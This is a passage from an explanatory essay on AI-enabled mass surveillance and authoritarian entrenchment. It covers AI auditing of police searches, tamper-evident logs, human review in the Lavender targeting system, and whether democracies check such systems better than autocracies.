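No government has yet used AI to make itself impossible to remove, so the argument for this danger is theoretical. An uprising usually needs opponents who find each other before the police find them, soldiers who will not fire on the crowd, and officials who stop carrying out orders. AI surveillance could expose the opponents early, armed drones could replace the soldiers, and AI agents could replace the officials. Amodei concludes that such a regime would be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow.

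The Chinese studies support only the first part of this argument. They measured local unrest and arrests over several years, not whether the regime would survive a national crisis. Nobody has shown that drones or AI agents could replace most of a country's soldiers and officials.

Dictators have also lost power to their own insiders more often than to crowds, and AI might make some insiders more dangerous. Barak points out that an AI bureaucracy would obey whoever controls its training or prompts. A ruler who relied on one would have to trust the few engineers who could change its instructions, and a rival who won them over could take control of the whole system. That might bring down the ruler without freeing the population, since the new ruler would have the same tools.

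Bostrom (2019) quotes a warning that a system of compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to dismantle, even if officials had respected the law for years, and too powerful if the wrong people ever gained control of it.

### Software that watches the watchers

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon relies partly on AI to catch abuse by its own officers. Barak likewise argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. The Stasi could not have assigned an inspector to every employee, but software could review every search an officer makes.

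Automated review might also expose fewer private details to people who could gossip about them or use them for blackmail. Airport body scanners once showed security staff an image of each passenger's body. Newer software examines the scan and shows staff only a generic outline with a mark where they should search. A surveillance system could similarly show an officer only the few clips it had flagged.

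The benefit is real, but it depends on whether the system deletes the rest of the footage, since an official can later look at anything it keeps. Surveillance that nobody notices may also provoke less resistance. People who discovered that a friend had informed on them had a personal reason to hate the Stasi, but people may feel less strongly about a program that read the same conversation.

Barak thinks safeguards against mass surveillance do not have to be perfect, because the surveillance is so extensive. If a monitor detects only 1 per cent of improper requests, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly detect at least one in a programme that makes 1,000 of them. A weak monitor could therefore expose a large political operation more reliably than one officer's search for his former wife, provided that its warning reached someone willing to act.

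### Who controls the auditor

Auditing software may send its warnings to the people who ordered the abuse. If a police chief controls the software, it can still catch a junior officer who is stalking someone, but it will not stop the chief from searching for journalists if he can exclude his own account or if only he receives the warnings.

The auditor's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. A program that checks only whether each search has a valid case number will approve a search for a protest organiser if a senior officer has opened a case against her. To detect political misuse, it would have to look for patterns across cases, such as whether the police investigate the government's critics more often than other people suspected of the same offences. The government would have little reason to ask for that check, so a court or legislature would need the power to require it.

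An auditor also needs complete and accurate logs. One technique gives each log entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an old entry would change every fingerprint after it, and an outsider with a copy of a recent fingerprint could detect this. But the technique cannot reveal a search that the system never recorded, or show that a recorded reason is true. Outside inspectors would also need to examine the system itself to make sure nobody could search it without leaving a record.

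Adding a human reviewer does not restore the check on abuse if the reviewer has no time or reason to disagree. *From Democracies to Autocracies* discusses Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets. The Israeli military said that analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. If the reports are right, analysts took part in every decision but had almost no chance to act as a check.

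### Why democracies may differ

An outside auditor needs courts, legislators or journalists whom the government cannot dismiss, and democracies have more of them. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that political systems differ less than this might suggest. The paper compares Sfera, Lavender and Flock with British police vans that use live facial recognition, a welfare fraud program in Amsterdam, and a system that police in Xinjiang use to monitor the Uyghur minority. It found weak oversight, broad data sharing and safeguards that users ignored in both democracies and autocracies, contrary to the initial expectation that the features that enable authoritarian practices would vary significantly between the two.

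Surveillance systems can also do great harm without being advanced or centrally controlled. The system in Xinjiang collects data with sophisticated cameras, but according to investigators it uses simple rules to select people for detention. Flock's network belongs to thousands of separate customers, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible or to shut the whole network down.

This is weak evidence that democracies are no safer, because the researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might prevent it to later work. Two systems could have the same enabling features but different safeguards. Six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed, are also too few to show how often abuse occurs under each kind of government.

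The later history of these systems supports the objection. Amsterdam's program was the only one that officials formally shut down, and the city cited tests showing that it was biased and performed worse than the existing process. Voters across the political spectrum have opposed Flock, according to The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), and several cities have since voted to remove or restrict its cameras. Xu also contrasts Western democracies, where Snowden's leaks led to a significant retreat in government surveillance, with dictatorships, where it kept growing.

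All of these corrections required someone outside the agency to learn what was happening. Amsterdam published its test results, Flock's cameras stand in public streets, and Snowden had access to the NSA's files. An agency that replaced most of its analysts with software could keep the same judges and oversight committees, but fewer insiders could warn them. A democracy could offset some of that loss by giving outside inspectors direct access to the agency's logs before the analysts leave.
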